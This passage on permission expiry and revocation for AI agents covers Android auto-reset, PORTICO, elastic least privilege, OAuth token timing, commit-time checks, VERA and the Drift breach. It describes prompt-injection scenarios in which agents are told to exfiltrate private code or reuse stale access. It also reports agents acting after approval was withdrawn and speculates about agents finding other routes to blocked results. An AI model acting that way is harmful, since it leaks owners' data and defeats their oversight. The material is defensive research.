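Many permissions on a phone belong to apps their owner no longer uses. According to the Android Open Source Project, users install more than 50 apps on average, and many go unused for long periods. Android 11 introduced a feature that resets an unused app's sensitive permissions after "a few months". According to Google's *App hibernation*, the reset has the same effect as the user changing each permission to "Deny" in the phone's settings. From Android 12, the phone also stops the app from running background jobs or receiving push notifications, and deletes its temporary files.

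The phone shows the user which apps it has put into this state. Opening an app takes it out of that state but doesn't restore its permissions, so the app has to request them again.

In May 2021 N-Marandi reported that Android had reset permissions for 8.5 million apps in the previous 14 days, presumably counting each phone's copy of an app separately. *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* (Visontay and Jiang, 2021) then announced that Google would extend the feature to phones running Android 6 to 10. The Register's *Google extends right-to-be-forgotten to app permissions on older Android devices* (2021) estimated that this would affect about two billion devices. These figures show how widely permissions can be removed automatically, but Google did not say how many users later restored the permissions, which would have shown how often the removal inconvenienced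 them.

A rule based on disuse also needs a definition of use. Opening an app or tapping one of its notifications counts, but dismissing a notification does not. An app can also count as used when another app or the operating system calls on part of it, even if its owner doesn't touch it. This makes sense for a password manager, which fills in passwords while the user is looking at something else. A Google spokesperson confirmed to The Register that the company deliberately doesn't say exactly how long "a few months" is, to make the rule harder to game.

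Some apps run in the background for good reason. A family-safety app that reports a child's location may go months without anyone opening it, and its failure could be serious. Developers can ask the user to exempt such an app, and Android automatically exempts some others, including those in a work profile.

The biggest gap in the rule is that it measures disuse for the whole app. A messaging app that someone opens every day keeps its microphone access even if they haven't recorded a voice message for a year. Under the same rule, an agent in daily use would keep all its permissions, however few it needed. Disuse would be a better trigger for agents if the system tracked it separately for each permission, as the cloud tools that compare permissions held with permissions used already do.

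Google's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* announced that Chrome would remove the permission to send notifications from websites the user had not interacted with recently. People interact with fewer than 1% of all notifications. In Google's tests, 9to5Google reports, the change significantly reduced notification overload with "only a minimal change in total notification clicks". This suggests that people had little interest in most of the notifications they lost, although Google did not give exact numbers for either effect. Users can easily restore the permission in Chrome's settings if it was removed by mistake.

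### Temporary access in organisations

Companies have long faced a similar problem with administrators, who occasionally need powerful access but are safer without it the rest of the time. They usually solve it with just-in-time access, which gives a person or program higher permissions when a job requires them and removes them soon afterwards. Parkinson and colleagues note that existing products do this for agents too. These products grant a request automatically, ask a person to approve it, or refuse it, depending on the role or the sensitivity of the resource.

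AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends giving agents credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes and cover only the current task. It recommends that agents request extra permissions separately for each operation that needs them, and that the system revoke those permissions automatically when the operation completes or the session expires. Session expiry therefore ends the access even if the software fails to detect that the operation has finished. Rules can also restrict access to set hours, so a payroll agent might be able to make payments only on the morning of payday.

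AWS warns that staff can fall into the habit of widening an agent's permissions to clear access errors without checking whether the requests were legitimate. The added permissions then stay in place because nobody withdraws them. With just-in-time access, they would expire within an hour.

A short-lived credential does little to limit an agent that can get a new one at any time. Suppose an agent's credential expires every 15 minutes, but a program renews it automatically for as long as the agent runs. A thief who copies the credential has at most 15 minutes to use it, but an injected instruction works through the agent itself, which still has access after every renewal. To protect against that, each renewal has to depend on something the agent doesn't control, such as a person's approval or a record that the task is still open. AWS recommends a permission boundary, which sets a maximum that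 the agent's role cannot exceed even if someone changes its policies.

### PORTICO and the end of a subtask

An expiry time set in advance is only an estimate of how long a job will take. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and removes each temporary permission when the subtask that needed it closes. Someone first writes a contract for the task. It lists what the agent can use from the start, what it can request later, which events end the extra access, and what it can never do.

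In Santos-Grueiro's main example, the agent has to pass a new timeout setting from one file, `src/api.py`, to another, `src/serialization.py`.

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its tests and the command that runs them.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It requests access to the second file, which the contract allows. PORTICO issues handles, which are temporary references that each work for only one resource and one kind of action.
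4. It uses the handles to read and edit the file.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the agent's list of available actions.
6. If the agent tries an old handle again, PORTICO rejects the call before it has any effect.

The agent can't keep its access by reporting that the subtask is still in progress. PORTICO acts only on events from trusted sources, such as tests it ran itself, a message from the software coordinating the work, or a decision by an authenticated person. It logs the model's own report that a subtask is complete but doesn't act on it.

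Santos-Grueiro tested the effect of removing access by comparing PORTICO with an otherwise matched system that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked them. Both systems completed all ten test runs. When the agent then tried to reuse the temporary access, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts and the matched system allowed all ten. In six more cases, Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight model, received a malicious instruction to reuse old access to change files, alter version-control data or contact an outside server. PORTICO blocked all six actions, and the matched system allowed them all.

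The matched system had no way to remove access, so it could only allow the reuse. The ten-to-nothing result therefore confirms that PORTICO's mechanism works as intended, but it is weak evidence of how often agents would misuse old permissions in ordinary work. Santos-Grueiro likewise warns against treating the six other cases as an estimate of how often attacks would succeed.

He also tested whether the agent attempted fewer forbidden actions when old options were removed from its list. In one set of tests, an agent with a broader list made 84 forbidden attempts, compared with 67 under PORTICO. In another set, the counts were 39 with the broader list and 48 under PORTICO. The broader-list system enforced the same rules and blocked every attempt in both sets, so the protection came from checking each handle before use. The evidence that a shorter list also changes the agent's behaviour is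 weak.

These guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- Every action goes through PORTICO. An agent with another route to a file or the network can avoid the checks.
- PORTICO's catalogue correctly identifies what each tool call will do. This is hard for shell commands, so PORTICO refuses those it can't classify or asks for explicit approval.
- PORTICO handles a closure before the agent's next call. If several calls can run at once, it has to check the handle again immediately before each one takes effect.
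- The contract is right. If it grants too much, PORTICO will enforce the mistake.

In 185 runs of coding tasks, many of which needed something outside the starting permissions, an agent completed 21% with fixed, narrow permissions and 87% when it could request temporary additions. With a fixed list of broadly useful tools, it completed 97% but sometimes strayed outside the task.

Removing permissions also kept the agent from finishing some tasks. In one set of 42 tests on real software projects, the agent completed 31 with PORTICO and all 42 when it could keep its temporary access. Some contracts closed access too early, some provided no trusted way to reopen it, and in other cases the agent failed to request it again. Better contracts would probably recover some of those 11 tasks, but somebody has to write or adapt one for each kind of task, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long that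 takes.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible scheme, elastic least privilege, in which an agent pays for extra access for as long as it holds it. The scheme has five main parts:

- The baseline is the small set of permissions the agent always has.
- The envelope is the most it can have unless its owner changes the policy.
- The ceiling is a set of operations and combinations that the organisation forbids outright.
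- A lease is the time limit on each extra permission.
- The budget is a supply of credit that the agent spends while it holds extra permissions, and that refills over time.

An extra permission ends when its lease runs out, when the agent gives it up, or when the budget reaches zero. The program that issues credentials enforces all three, so access ends even if the agent has stopped cooperating. More powerful permissions use more of the budget and have shorter leases. In the suggested settings, reading has a weight of 1 and a maximum lease of 60 minutes, while writing has a weight of 3 and a maximum lease of 20 minutes.

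The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. The main one has three parts, and it closely resembles Willison's lethal trifecta: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. If *p* is the share of the combination that the agent already has, the multiplier is

*s* = 1/(1 − *p*)

With one of the three parts, *p* is 1/3 and *s* is 1/(2/3), or 1.5. With two, *p* is 2/3 and *s* is 1/(1/3), or 3. With all three, *p* is 1 and the formula divides by zero, so *s* is undefined. The issuer refuses a request for the third part before calculating how much budget it would use, however much remains.

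The programmer with 50 repositories has an agent whose baseline lets it read public issues, which are untrusted input, so its multiplier starts at 1.5. To fix a build in her public repository, the agent can add permission to read the code, which uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository lets the agent send data out, which raises the multiplier to 3. The higher multiplier applies to every extra permission the agent holds, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

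An agent that takes read and write access at the start and keeps both for 20 minutes spends 240 units. One that reads for six minutes, adds write access for another six and then gives up both spends 93. That total includes a small surcharge for making a second request soon after the first, which raises the rate from 12 to 14 units a minute while the agent can write. An agent that makes a burst of requests spends more, but the surcharge fades over time.

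The budget limits how much extra access an agent can hold, even if an attacker controls the agent. In the example, the budget has a capacity of 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute, so an agent can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in an hour unless the owner adds more. At a multiplier of 3, 900 units cover at most 300 minutes of reading one repository, or about 37 minutes each for eight repositories.

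Parkinson and colleagues simulate an attack in which a public issue contains instructions for the agent to collect the programmer's private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for another. The owner then sees a single request for 22 more, which looks suspicious during a task to summarise issues, and does not answer it. The budget runs out, and all eight permissions end more than 40 minutes before their leases would have. The agent never publishes anything, because it already has untrusted input and sensitive data, and the ceiling prevents it from adding the ability to publish.

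The ceiling was the important protection here, because the agent had access to each private repository for between 11 and 18 minutes. That is long enough to read a lot of code, and ending the permission does not erase what the agent has read. Parkinson and colleagues concede that a disclosure can take seconds, and recommend that any irreversible action either fall under the ceiling or need approval every time. The ceiling also obstructs legitimate work. An agent that has read private code and untrusted text could not move part of that code into a public project without a special exception or a trusted step that cleans the material first.

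Elastic least privilege is a proposal that has not been evaluated. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers in their simulation to make the scheme's behaviour easy to see, and they don't present the simulation as evidence that the scheme works. The least certain part is whether agents will respond to prices. A model has no natural reason to save its budget, and it might ignore the prices or spend so little that it abandons the task. The limits would apply in either case, provided that every credential the agent can reach comes through the issuer.

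### Interrupted work and repeated prompts

Users complained about frequent expiry when Apple was testing macOS Sequoia in 2024. According to TidBITS's *Apple Reduces Excessive Sequoia Permission Requests, Shifts to Monthly* (2024), an early version asked users every week, and after every restart or logout, whether each app could still record the screen. Many ordinary programs need this permission, including Zoom, Slack and Photoshop. After the complaints, which 9to5Mac describes as "a lot of blowback", Apple changed the interval to a month and stopped asking after restarts.

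Someone who regularly uses *n* apps that each need renewal every *d* days will see about 365*n*/*d* prompts a year. For six apps, that is about 313 with weekly renewal and 73 with monthly renewal, not counting restarts. Nearly all of these prompts concern apps she wants to keep using, so they are likely to cause approval fatigue.

Refusing or missing a renewal can also stop work. The University of Michigan's *New Alerts in MacOS Sequoia Regarding Screensharing or Finding a Local Device* warned staff that some apps could get access for at most a month at a time, and could not share the screen without it. Someone might discover that access has lapsed at the start of an online lecture. An agent that loses access halfway through a job can do more damage. For example, it might rename a function in only half the files that use it, which would break the program.

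Permissions that expire after a period of disuse cause far fewer interruptions than those that expire after a fixed time, because the renewal prompt appears only if someone returns to an app they had abandoned. Expiry after disuse suits large numbers of low-risk permissions, where a few extra months of access do little harm. Short time limits make more sense for powerful permissions that people rarely need, such as deleting a database, because each renewal is then unusual enough to deserve attention.

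Agents that work unattended need another arrangement, because nobody is there to renew a nightly job's permission if it expires at two in the morning, and giving the agent permanent access would defeat the purpose of expiry. The operator can instead have the scheduler issue the permission when the job starts and remove it when the job ends, with a time limit in case the job hangs. The agent then has access for perhaps 20 minutes a night. The scheduler needs careful protection because it must keep the power to issue that permission.

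## What a revocation stops and what it leaves running

People set an expiry time in advance, but someone who revokes a permission usually wants the agent to stop immediately. How soon it stops depends on how the service checks the agent's token and what work the agent has already handed to other programs.

Suppose an accounting firm has an agent that reads client files and sends monthly statements by email. The agent receives a 60-minute access token at 10:00. At 10:10 the office manager opens the connected-apps page and clicks "Remove access".

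### Cancelling the tokens

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defined a standard request for withdrawing a token. The agent program sends the token to the authorisation server, which confirms that it issued the token to that program and then invalidates the token. A program can do this when its user logs out or uninstalls it, so that no forgotten grant remains. The office manager's click works differently, because it comes from the account holder and not from the program. Each service decides how to handle revocation by account holders, and the standard only notes for developers that a token may stop working at any time.

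The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. If a server supports both, revoking the refresh token should also revoke every access token from the same grant. If it doesn't, the agent's current access token keeps working. Revoking only the access token may achieve even less, because the server can leave the refresh token active and the agent can use it to get a new access token a moment later.

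A success response also doesn't prove that a token was revoked, because the server sends the same response when the token it receives is invalid. A program that submits the wrong string by mistake will therefore appear to have revoked something. If the server responds that it is temporarily unavailable, the program has to act as if the token still exists and try again. Lodderstedt and colleagues also accept that a revocation may reach some of a provider's servers later than others.

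### How long access continues

Some access tokens are self-contained, meaning they hold everything the service needs to check them, including their expiry time. The service doesn't have to contact the authorisation server, so checks are fast and still work when that server is down. But the service also can't detect that someone has revoked the grant, so it accepts the token until it expires.

If the office manager's click cancels only the refresh token, the agent can use its access token until 11:00, 50 minutes after she clicked. With five-minute tokens, it would have at most five minutes. A token with lifetime *L* that is *a* minutes old has *L* − *a* minutes left. The manager can't see *a*, and the program may have collected a new token one second before she clicked, so she should plan for the whole of *L*. If revocations come at random moments, the average delay is *L*/2, which is 30 minutes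 for a one-hour token and two and a half minutes for a five-minute token.

At 20 calls a minute, an agent can make 1,000 calls in 50 minutes and 100 in five. An agent that runs all day needs 288 five-minute tokens instead of 24 hourly ones, but a program handles the renewals automatically.

Other tokens are only reference numbers, and the service has to look up what they stand for. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way for a service to ask the authorisation server whether a token is still active. If the service checks at every call, a revocation takes effect almost immediately, provided that the server has cancelled the access token as well as the refresh token. This adds a request to each call. If the service saves the answer for ten minutes to avoid those requests, a revocation can take up to ten minutes to take effect.

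One service can also notify another of a change, so that the second can reduce access before a session or token expires. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages for this and explicitly covers "robotic" users as well as human ones. The accounting firm's identity provider (the service that handles its logins) could notify the mail service that the agent's session was over.

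The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes messages that report a revoked session, a changed credential or a device that no longer meets security requirements. These messages work only between services that have agreed to exchange them, and the receiving service still has to act. A product can also comply with the profile without supporting all three uses, so an operator who relies on early termination should test it with the services its agent uses.

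| How the service checks the access token | How long the agent could keep access after 10:10 |
|---|---|
| Reads a self-contained token that lasts 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Reads a self-contained token that lasts five minutes | At most five minutes |
| Asks the authorisation server at every call | Until the server marks the access token inactive |
| Acts on warnings from the identity provider | Until the warning arrives and the service acts on it |

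The manager might also press "stop" in the agent program, but this leaves the tokens valid. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that their stop controls were weaker than their names imply.

### Work already under way

Even when every token stops working at once, the agent may have already started work that no longer depends on its token. For one client's statement, the possibilities at 10:10 are roughly these.

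| Stage | Where the statement is | What revocation can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The agent intends to write and send it | Everything, because the agent's next call to the service fails |
| Queued | A job in the firm's own system is waiting to send it | The sending, if the job needs the agent's token or checks the grant again when it runs |
| Submitted | The mail service has accepted the request | Usually nothing, unless the service checks again before sending |
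| Completed | The mail service has sent it | Nothing |
| Delivered | The client has it | Nothing |

The queued stage is the easiest to overlook. If the queue sends mail with its own credential, the agent's permission mattered only when the job entered the queue, so revoking it now won't stop the statement from going out at noon. To stop it, the manager has to find and delete the job.

In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) defines an action's effect frontier as the last point at which anyone can still prevent it. He looked for this point in four widely used systems and found that a service could report too early that a revocation was complete. One of the systems was Kafka, which companies use to pass records between programs through a group of servers. He paused a program's write request after it had passed its permission check, then deleted the program's permission to write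 and waited until every server had applied the change. The paused request could still add its record afterwards.

Similarly, NATS, another messaging system, could report that no messages were stored or pending while a program was still working on one it had already received and could publish the result. An administrator who saw the empty queue would reasonably conclude that nothing more would happen.

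For Kafka, Santos-Grueiro built a gate that refuses new requests under the revoked permission and waits for earlier requests to finish before confirming the revocation to the administrator. Those earlier requests may still write their records. In his test deployment, the gate worked without holding up unrelated requests, but the test covered only one type of write on a fixed group of servers. He chose the four systems for their different designs, so the results don't show how common such gaps are.

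Under his definition, a grant has ended when it can produce no new authorisations and the ones it has already produced can no longer lead to an action that the policy rejects. A harmless job may therefore keep running. This seems right for most revocations, since stopping every process could leave a database half updated, but somebody has to decide in advance which late actions are acceptable.

Completed work can sometimes be reversed, but reversing it is a new action that needs its own permission. If the agent had submitted 40 of 100 statements and 12 contained an error, it could not send corrections after 10:10. The firm might not be able to tell which statements went out. Zhou and Zhang point out that a lost acknowledgement can leave delivery uncertain, and that retrying may then repeat an action that had succeeded. The firm therefore needs a person or another account that can read the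 mail service's records and correct the errors.

Reading, unlike the agent's other actions, leaves nothing in the service to reverse. If the agent changes a client's address, the firm can change it back in its database. But once the agent has read a client's tax return, revocation only blocks further access to the original and leaves every copy in place. Whoever holds the copies has to delete them, and the firm usually has no way to check that they did.

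### Checking authority when an action takes effect

The gap at the submitted stage arises because a service checks permission first and acts later. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, July 2026) proposes commit-time authorisation, which moves the decisive check to the moment of the action. In the paper's main example, an agent has approval to release a new version of some software. It prepares the release, and then the owner withdraws the approval. A check that looks only for changes to the software, its destination or its specification finds none, so the service publishes the release without permission.

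Under his rule, the service may apply an action only if it has one complete justification for it at that moment. For the accounting firm's statement, the justification would have these parts:

- The firm's approval to send the statement is still in force.
- The facts behind the approval still hold, such as the client's email address.
- Any earlier step it depends on, such as a partner's review, is finished.
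- The message about to go out is exactly the one the approval covers.
- Nobody has cancelled the job that is sending it.

When a service checks whether a change is approved, all the evidence it relies on has to belong to the same approval. Suppose an owner approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. Someone edits the ticket, creating version 8, and the owner approves the change for that version but later withdraws this second approval. If the service checks separately for a live approval and for evidence about the current version, the old approval satisfies the first check and the withdrawn one satisfies the second, even though no live approval covers version 8.

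The check and the action must also happen as a single step, or a revocation could arrive between them. This is simple when one service holds both the approval and the data. When different services hold them, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for that exact action, and the data service uses it up as it makes the change. PORTICO, which withdraws a coding agent's access when a subtask closes, needs a similar last-moment check when several calls run at the same time.

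The tool an agent uses can make the check impossible. In *When Does Authorization End?*, an application approves one version of a proposed code change and tells GitHub's MCP server to merge it, but someone may add to the code just before the merge. GitHub's ordinary API lets the caller name the reviewed version and refuses the merge if the code has changed since. The MCP tool that Santos-Grueiro tested had no such option, and in a controlled run it merged a version nobody had reviewed. Looking at the code again first doesn't solve this, because someone can still change it between that look and the merge.

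He also collected 17 security advisories for three agent products, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the agent did something the approval had never covered, so a faster revocation would not have prevented the failure. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy.

Even a capable model may not notice a withdrawn approval unless it is told. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks in which the prompt stated the authorisation rule and somebody then changed a relevant fact. When the agents got a timely notice, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly finished the task with an unauthorised action, even when they could have discovered the change with one of their own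 tools, evidently because they seldom checked.

In a further test, agents fixed bugs and published the results. The service carried out all 12 releases whose approval the owner had revoked when it checked only whether the software had changed, but none with the commit-time check. In 11 of the 12 blocked cases, the agent then published to a test site it had separate permission to use. This was legitimate because the instructions had named the test site as a fallback, but an agent without such an instruction might look for another way to the same result.

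The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took around 50 milliseconds. Preparing for it is harder, because someone has to list every fact that an approval depends on, every protected action has to pass through the check, and the services that confirm the facts have to report them truthfully. If the approval service is down, legitimate work may stop too. The method also does nothing about information the agent has already disclosed.

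### Revoking a delegation

The accounting firm's agent may have delegated some of its work to sub-agents, and any sub-agent with its own credential may need a separate revocation. The standard revocation request defined by Lodderstedt and colleagues names a single token and can also revoke others from the same grant, but it can't revoke a key issued by a different service.

Deciding what a revocation should stop is harder when agents are shared. Suppose the firm's scheduling agent and billing agent have each authorised a document agent, which has authorised a translation agent. If the manager withdraws the scheduling agent's delegation, should the document agent stop?

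Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly which agents should lose access. If *G* is the network of delegations for some permission and reach(*G*) is the set of agents with an unbroken chain of delegations from a trusted starting point, then withdrawing the delegation *e* should remove exactly

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

which is the set of agents that had a chain before and have none after. In the firm's case this set is empty, because the billing agent's delegation still supports both the document agent and the translation agent.

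Simpler methods can revoke too much or too little. One cancels the delegation and everything below it, which would wrongly cut off the document and translation agents in the middle of the billing agent's work. Another follows the chain only through the operator's own records. If the billing agent had never delegated anything and the translation agent belonged to an outside company, this method would stop the document agent but miss the translation agent, which would keep working with authority from a chain that no longer exists.

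When several delegations are withdrawn at once, software that checks them one at a time can leave agents running that should stop. If the manager withdraws the scheduling and billing delegations together, the document agent should stop. But when the software checks either delegation, it treats the other as still supporting the agent, so it leaves the agent running. Liu and colleagues tested this method on almost 40,000 sets of delegations in randomly generated networks, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. An operator is most likely to withdraw many delegations together after a security incident, when a missed agent matters most.

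Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, in LangGraph, a framework for building systems of several agents. The runs produced 320 cases in which a shared agent lost one delegation and kept another. VERA's rule preserved the shared agent in all 320, while cancelling everything below the revoked delegation removed it in all 320. These totals are less impressive than they sound, because the repeated runs covered far fewer than 320 distinct situations and the rule itself defines the right answer. The useful finding is that 13 of the 25 combinations included an agent with more than one source of authority, though Liu and colleagues designed the workflows themselves and don't claim that ordinary systems would show the same share.

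VERA's rule isn't suitable for every revocation. If the document agent has been compromised, the manager should disable it altogether, whoever else has authorised it. If the firm's policy requires both the scheduling and the billing agent to agree, losing either agent's approval should end the access, which requires a different formula.

Liu and colleagues do not cover how revocations are delivered. They suggest that a delivery system should limit the number of calls an agent can make on outdated authority. That number is the agent's call rate multiplied by the sum of the token's lifetime and the delivery delay. An agent that makes 20 calls a minute, with five-minute tokens and a one-minute delivery delay, can make 20 × (5 + 1) = 120 such calls.

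### Proving that old work has stopped

VERA establishes that the document agent may keep working, but not what should happen to a job it had already started for the scheduling agent. If the job continues, the withdrawn delegation still has effects through an agent that is authorised for something else. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem in a protocol from September.

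A task can appear to have stopped while work it started continues. In one example, a controller asks a task to cancel and receives a success response, revokes the token that started the task, and sees that the local program has exited. But the task had earlier put a message in a queue and made a reservation with another service. A shared worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into, for example, a purchase. The controller's three observations were correct, but none of them covered the queue.

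The protocol aims for a state called root-scoped quiescence. A root is an original grant from which other authority derives. After a root is withdrawn, the system is quiescent for that root when nothing that relies on the grant can cause a new protected action. Work that doesn't rely on that grant can continue.

1. A central ledger retires the current version of the grant and fixes the list of services and message channels that work under it could have reached. Nobody can derive new authority from that version afterwards. This is the cut.
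2. Software finds every task, credential and message that relies on the retired version. Each one must carry a record of the grant it is actually using, because a list of grants that could have covered it would not settle the matter.
3. Each service installs a fence, which is a check at the point where an action takes effect. The fence refuses anything that relies on the retired version. For each action that the service accepted before the fence was in place, it issues a receipt.
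4. Work that another current grant fully supports can switch to that grant. The switch needs a fresh authorisation decision and can't widen what the work is allowed to do.
5. Each service sends a signed report, and a verifier matches every message that one service sent with a record of what became of it at the other end.

The last step deals with messages in transit. While a message is on its way between two services, the sender can correctly report that it has nothing left to send, and the receiver that it has received nothing.

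The verifier then gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the evidence is complete and shows that the old grant can no longer cause a new action. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found something specific that is still open, such as an unfinished task. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. The passage of time alone never changes either of these last two verdicts to "quiescent", so an operator can't treat an hour of silence as proof that an agent has stopped.

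Zhu and Wang ran 17 tests, and all of them came out as the protocol predicts.

| What happened in the test | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The controller only cancelled the task | 2 | A late action went through after the cancellation |
| The ledger made the cut, but the service had no fence | 1 | Not quiescent, and the late action went through |
| The ledger made the cut and the service had a fence, including after a restart and with an out-of-date process | 4 | Quiescent, and the service refused the late action |
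| Work switched to another current grant | 1 | Quiescent, and the work continued |
| The service had accepted two actions before the fence | 1 | Quiescent, with a receipt for each |
| A task or message was still open | 2 | Not quiescent |
| A service's state was hidden, or its fence was missing | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Someone repeated a request, or presented invalid evidence or authority | 4 | The ledger accepted an exact repeat and refused the rest |

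The first three rows make a fair comparison because the late action was already scheduled in every case and only the controls differed. The fence stopped the action, but neither cancelling the task nor retiring the grant in the ledger did. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to hide a violation.

The tests recorded harmless actions on one machine, without using any real services. Names such as MCP and OAuth only described the kind of service each test represented. The tests therefore show that the software follows its own rules, but not whether a bank or a mail provider could follow them too.

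The protocol's main weakness is that every service involved has to list its unfinished work, install a fence and sign reports. If a single service does none of this, the verdict stays "indeterminate", possibly for good. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier could avoid this. If two services respond identically to every query but one has a delayed action waiting, nobody outside can tell them apart, so a verifier that passed the safe one would also pass the other. An operator who tried the protocol with ordinary commercial services today would probably get "indeterminate" most of the time. Even that would be useful if the report named the service at fault, because the operator could then contact it or stop using it for sensitive work.

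A verdict of "quiescent" doesn't reverse actions that came before the fence or erase what an agent has read, and it covers only the services on the list from the first step.

VERA would be easier to adopt, because it needs signed records of who delegated what to whom but doesn't require outside services to account for their unfinished work. Knowing who is still authorised may be enough for an agent that only answers questions, but if an agent places orders or moves money through several companies, the operator also needs to know what work is still queued.

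### Salesloft Drift

A platform can revoke an agent's access for all its customers at once, as happened with Drift in August 2025. Drift is a chat agent for company websites, made by the sales software firm Salesloft. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and attackers stole the OAuth tokens for those connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), a first-hand account by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, reports that the attackers exported data from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift.

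A customer could have disconnected Drift earlier, but most had no reason to suspect it. *The impact of the Salesloft Drift breach on Cloudflare and our customers* (2025) reports that the attackers took data from Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, between 12 and 17 August. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, three days after the tokens had stopped working. If the platform had waited for each customer to decide, the attackers would have kept their access for longer. Companies the attackers had never touched also lost a working connection without being asked, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff when nobody can yet tell which tokens have been stolen.

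The mass revocation applied only to Salesforce. On 28 August Google reported that the attackers had also read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August, using tokens for Drift's email feature. Google revoked those tokens separately and advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

Revoking Drift's access to Salesforce could not bring back the records the attackers had already exported, some of which contained further credentials. According to Google, the attackers searched the data for passwords and access keys to other services. Cloudflare searched the text of its stolen support cases and found 104 of its API tokens. It had seen no suspicious use of them, but it replaced them all because revoking Drift's access had not disabled them.

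## When an operator consents in place of the people affected

The customer records that attackers exported through Drift contained details of people who had never dealt with Salesloft. Each company that connected Drift to Salesforce had agreed to the access on those people's behalf, and they could not reverse its decision. Many agents similarly handle other people's data after an operator agrees to the access.

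### What consent assumes

When someone presses "Allow" on a consent screen, other people usually accept that the decision was hers to make. That is reasonable if four things are true:

- She understands what the agent is asking for.
- She is free to refuse.
- She bears the consequences if the decision goes badly.
- She can withdraw her agreement later.

European data protection law has rules about whether people understand what they consent to, choose freely and can withdraw. Its definition of consent doesn't address who bears the consequences, presumably because it treats consent as a decision people make about their own data. Yet others defer to a person's consent in large part because that person bears the consequences. Someone whose own medical letters might leak has a reason to read the request, and if she doesn't, the loss is mainly hers. An operator who consents to the use of other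 people's letters lacks that reason, and the loss falls mainly on those people.

The table below shows whether the conditions hold in four common arrangements. It describes the position of the person or organisation that decides, and that of others where it differs.

| Arrangement | Understands the request | Free to refuse | Bears the consequences | Can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A consumer sets up her own agent | Often only partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
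| An employee connects a work account | Often only partly | Yes, unless her manager expects it | Slightly | Yes, and so can an administrator |
| An administrator consents for all staff | Better than most staff | Yes, but the staff are not | Slightly | Yes, but the staff cannot |
| An operator's agent handles customers' data | Yes, but customers may not know about the agent | Yes, but customers may have to go elsewhere | Partly | Yes, but customers can usually only ask |

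The consumer comes closest to meeting all four conditions. She can disconnect a scheduling assistant from her mail if she regrets connecting it, and most of what it reads is about her. But her mailbox also holds messages from friends, and a friend who wrote to her about an illness hasn't agreed to let the assistant read that message.

An employee who connects the same assistant to a work mailbox saves time, but a leak would mainly hurt her employer, colleagues and clients. She can consent freely if she chose the tool herself, but probably not if her manager told the whole team to use it.

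When an administrator approves an agent that reads every mailbox in a company of 2,000 people, he consents on behalf of 1,999 others whose mailboxes it will read, though he should understand the request better than most of them do.

Customers are even further from the decision. The letting agency that uses an agent to sort tenants' email saves staff time, and it could lose business or face a fine if something goes wrong. But a leak would expose the tenants' bank details and medical needs. A tenant who dislikes the arrangement can complain, or telephone instead of writing, but she can't switch the agent off herself.

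### Administrator consent in Microsoft Entra

Many organisations manage their staff's accounts through Microsoft Entra, which also controls the apps and agents that can use those accounts. According to Microsoft, an organisation can choose from three built-in settings for consent by ordinary users:

- Users cannot consent to any new permissions.
- Users can consent to apps from verified publishers, or from their own organisation, but only for permissions that an administrator has classed as low impact.
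- Users can consent to any app, except for permissions that always require an administrator.

If an employee can't consent to an app, the organisation can let her request approval. She types a justification into an "Approval required" window, and a reviewer decides.

An administrator with enough authority can also consent for the entire organisation, for example by ticking a box, unticked by default, on Microsoft's ordinary consent prompt. Staff then see no prompt for that app unless it requests a permission the administrator hasn't granted. Administrator consent can also let an app call a service directly when no user is signed in, as an agent that works overnight might need to do. Microsoft calls consenting for the whole organisation sensitive because it can give the app's publisher access to much of the organisation's data, including every mailbox.

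Staff can still find out what the administrator agreed to. Microsoft's *Edit or revoke application permissions in the My Apps portal* describes a window with one list of permissions that the employee granted and another of those that an administrator granted on her behalf. She can revoke only the permissions she granted herself. Microsoft explains that the organisation's policy often requires the others. An employee who objects to an agent reading her mail therefore has to persuade an administrator to remove it. No prompt told her about the agent, so she first has to think of checking the list.

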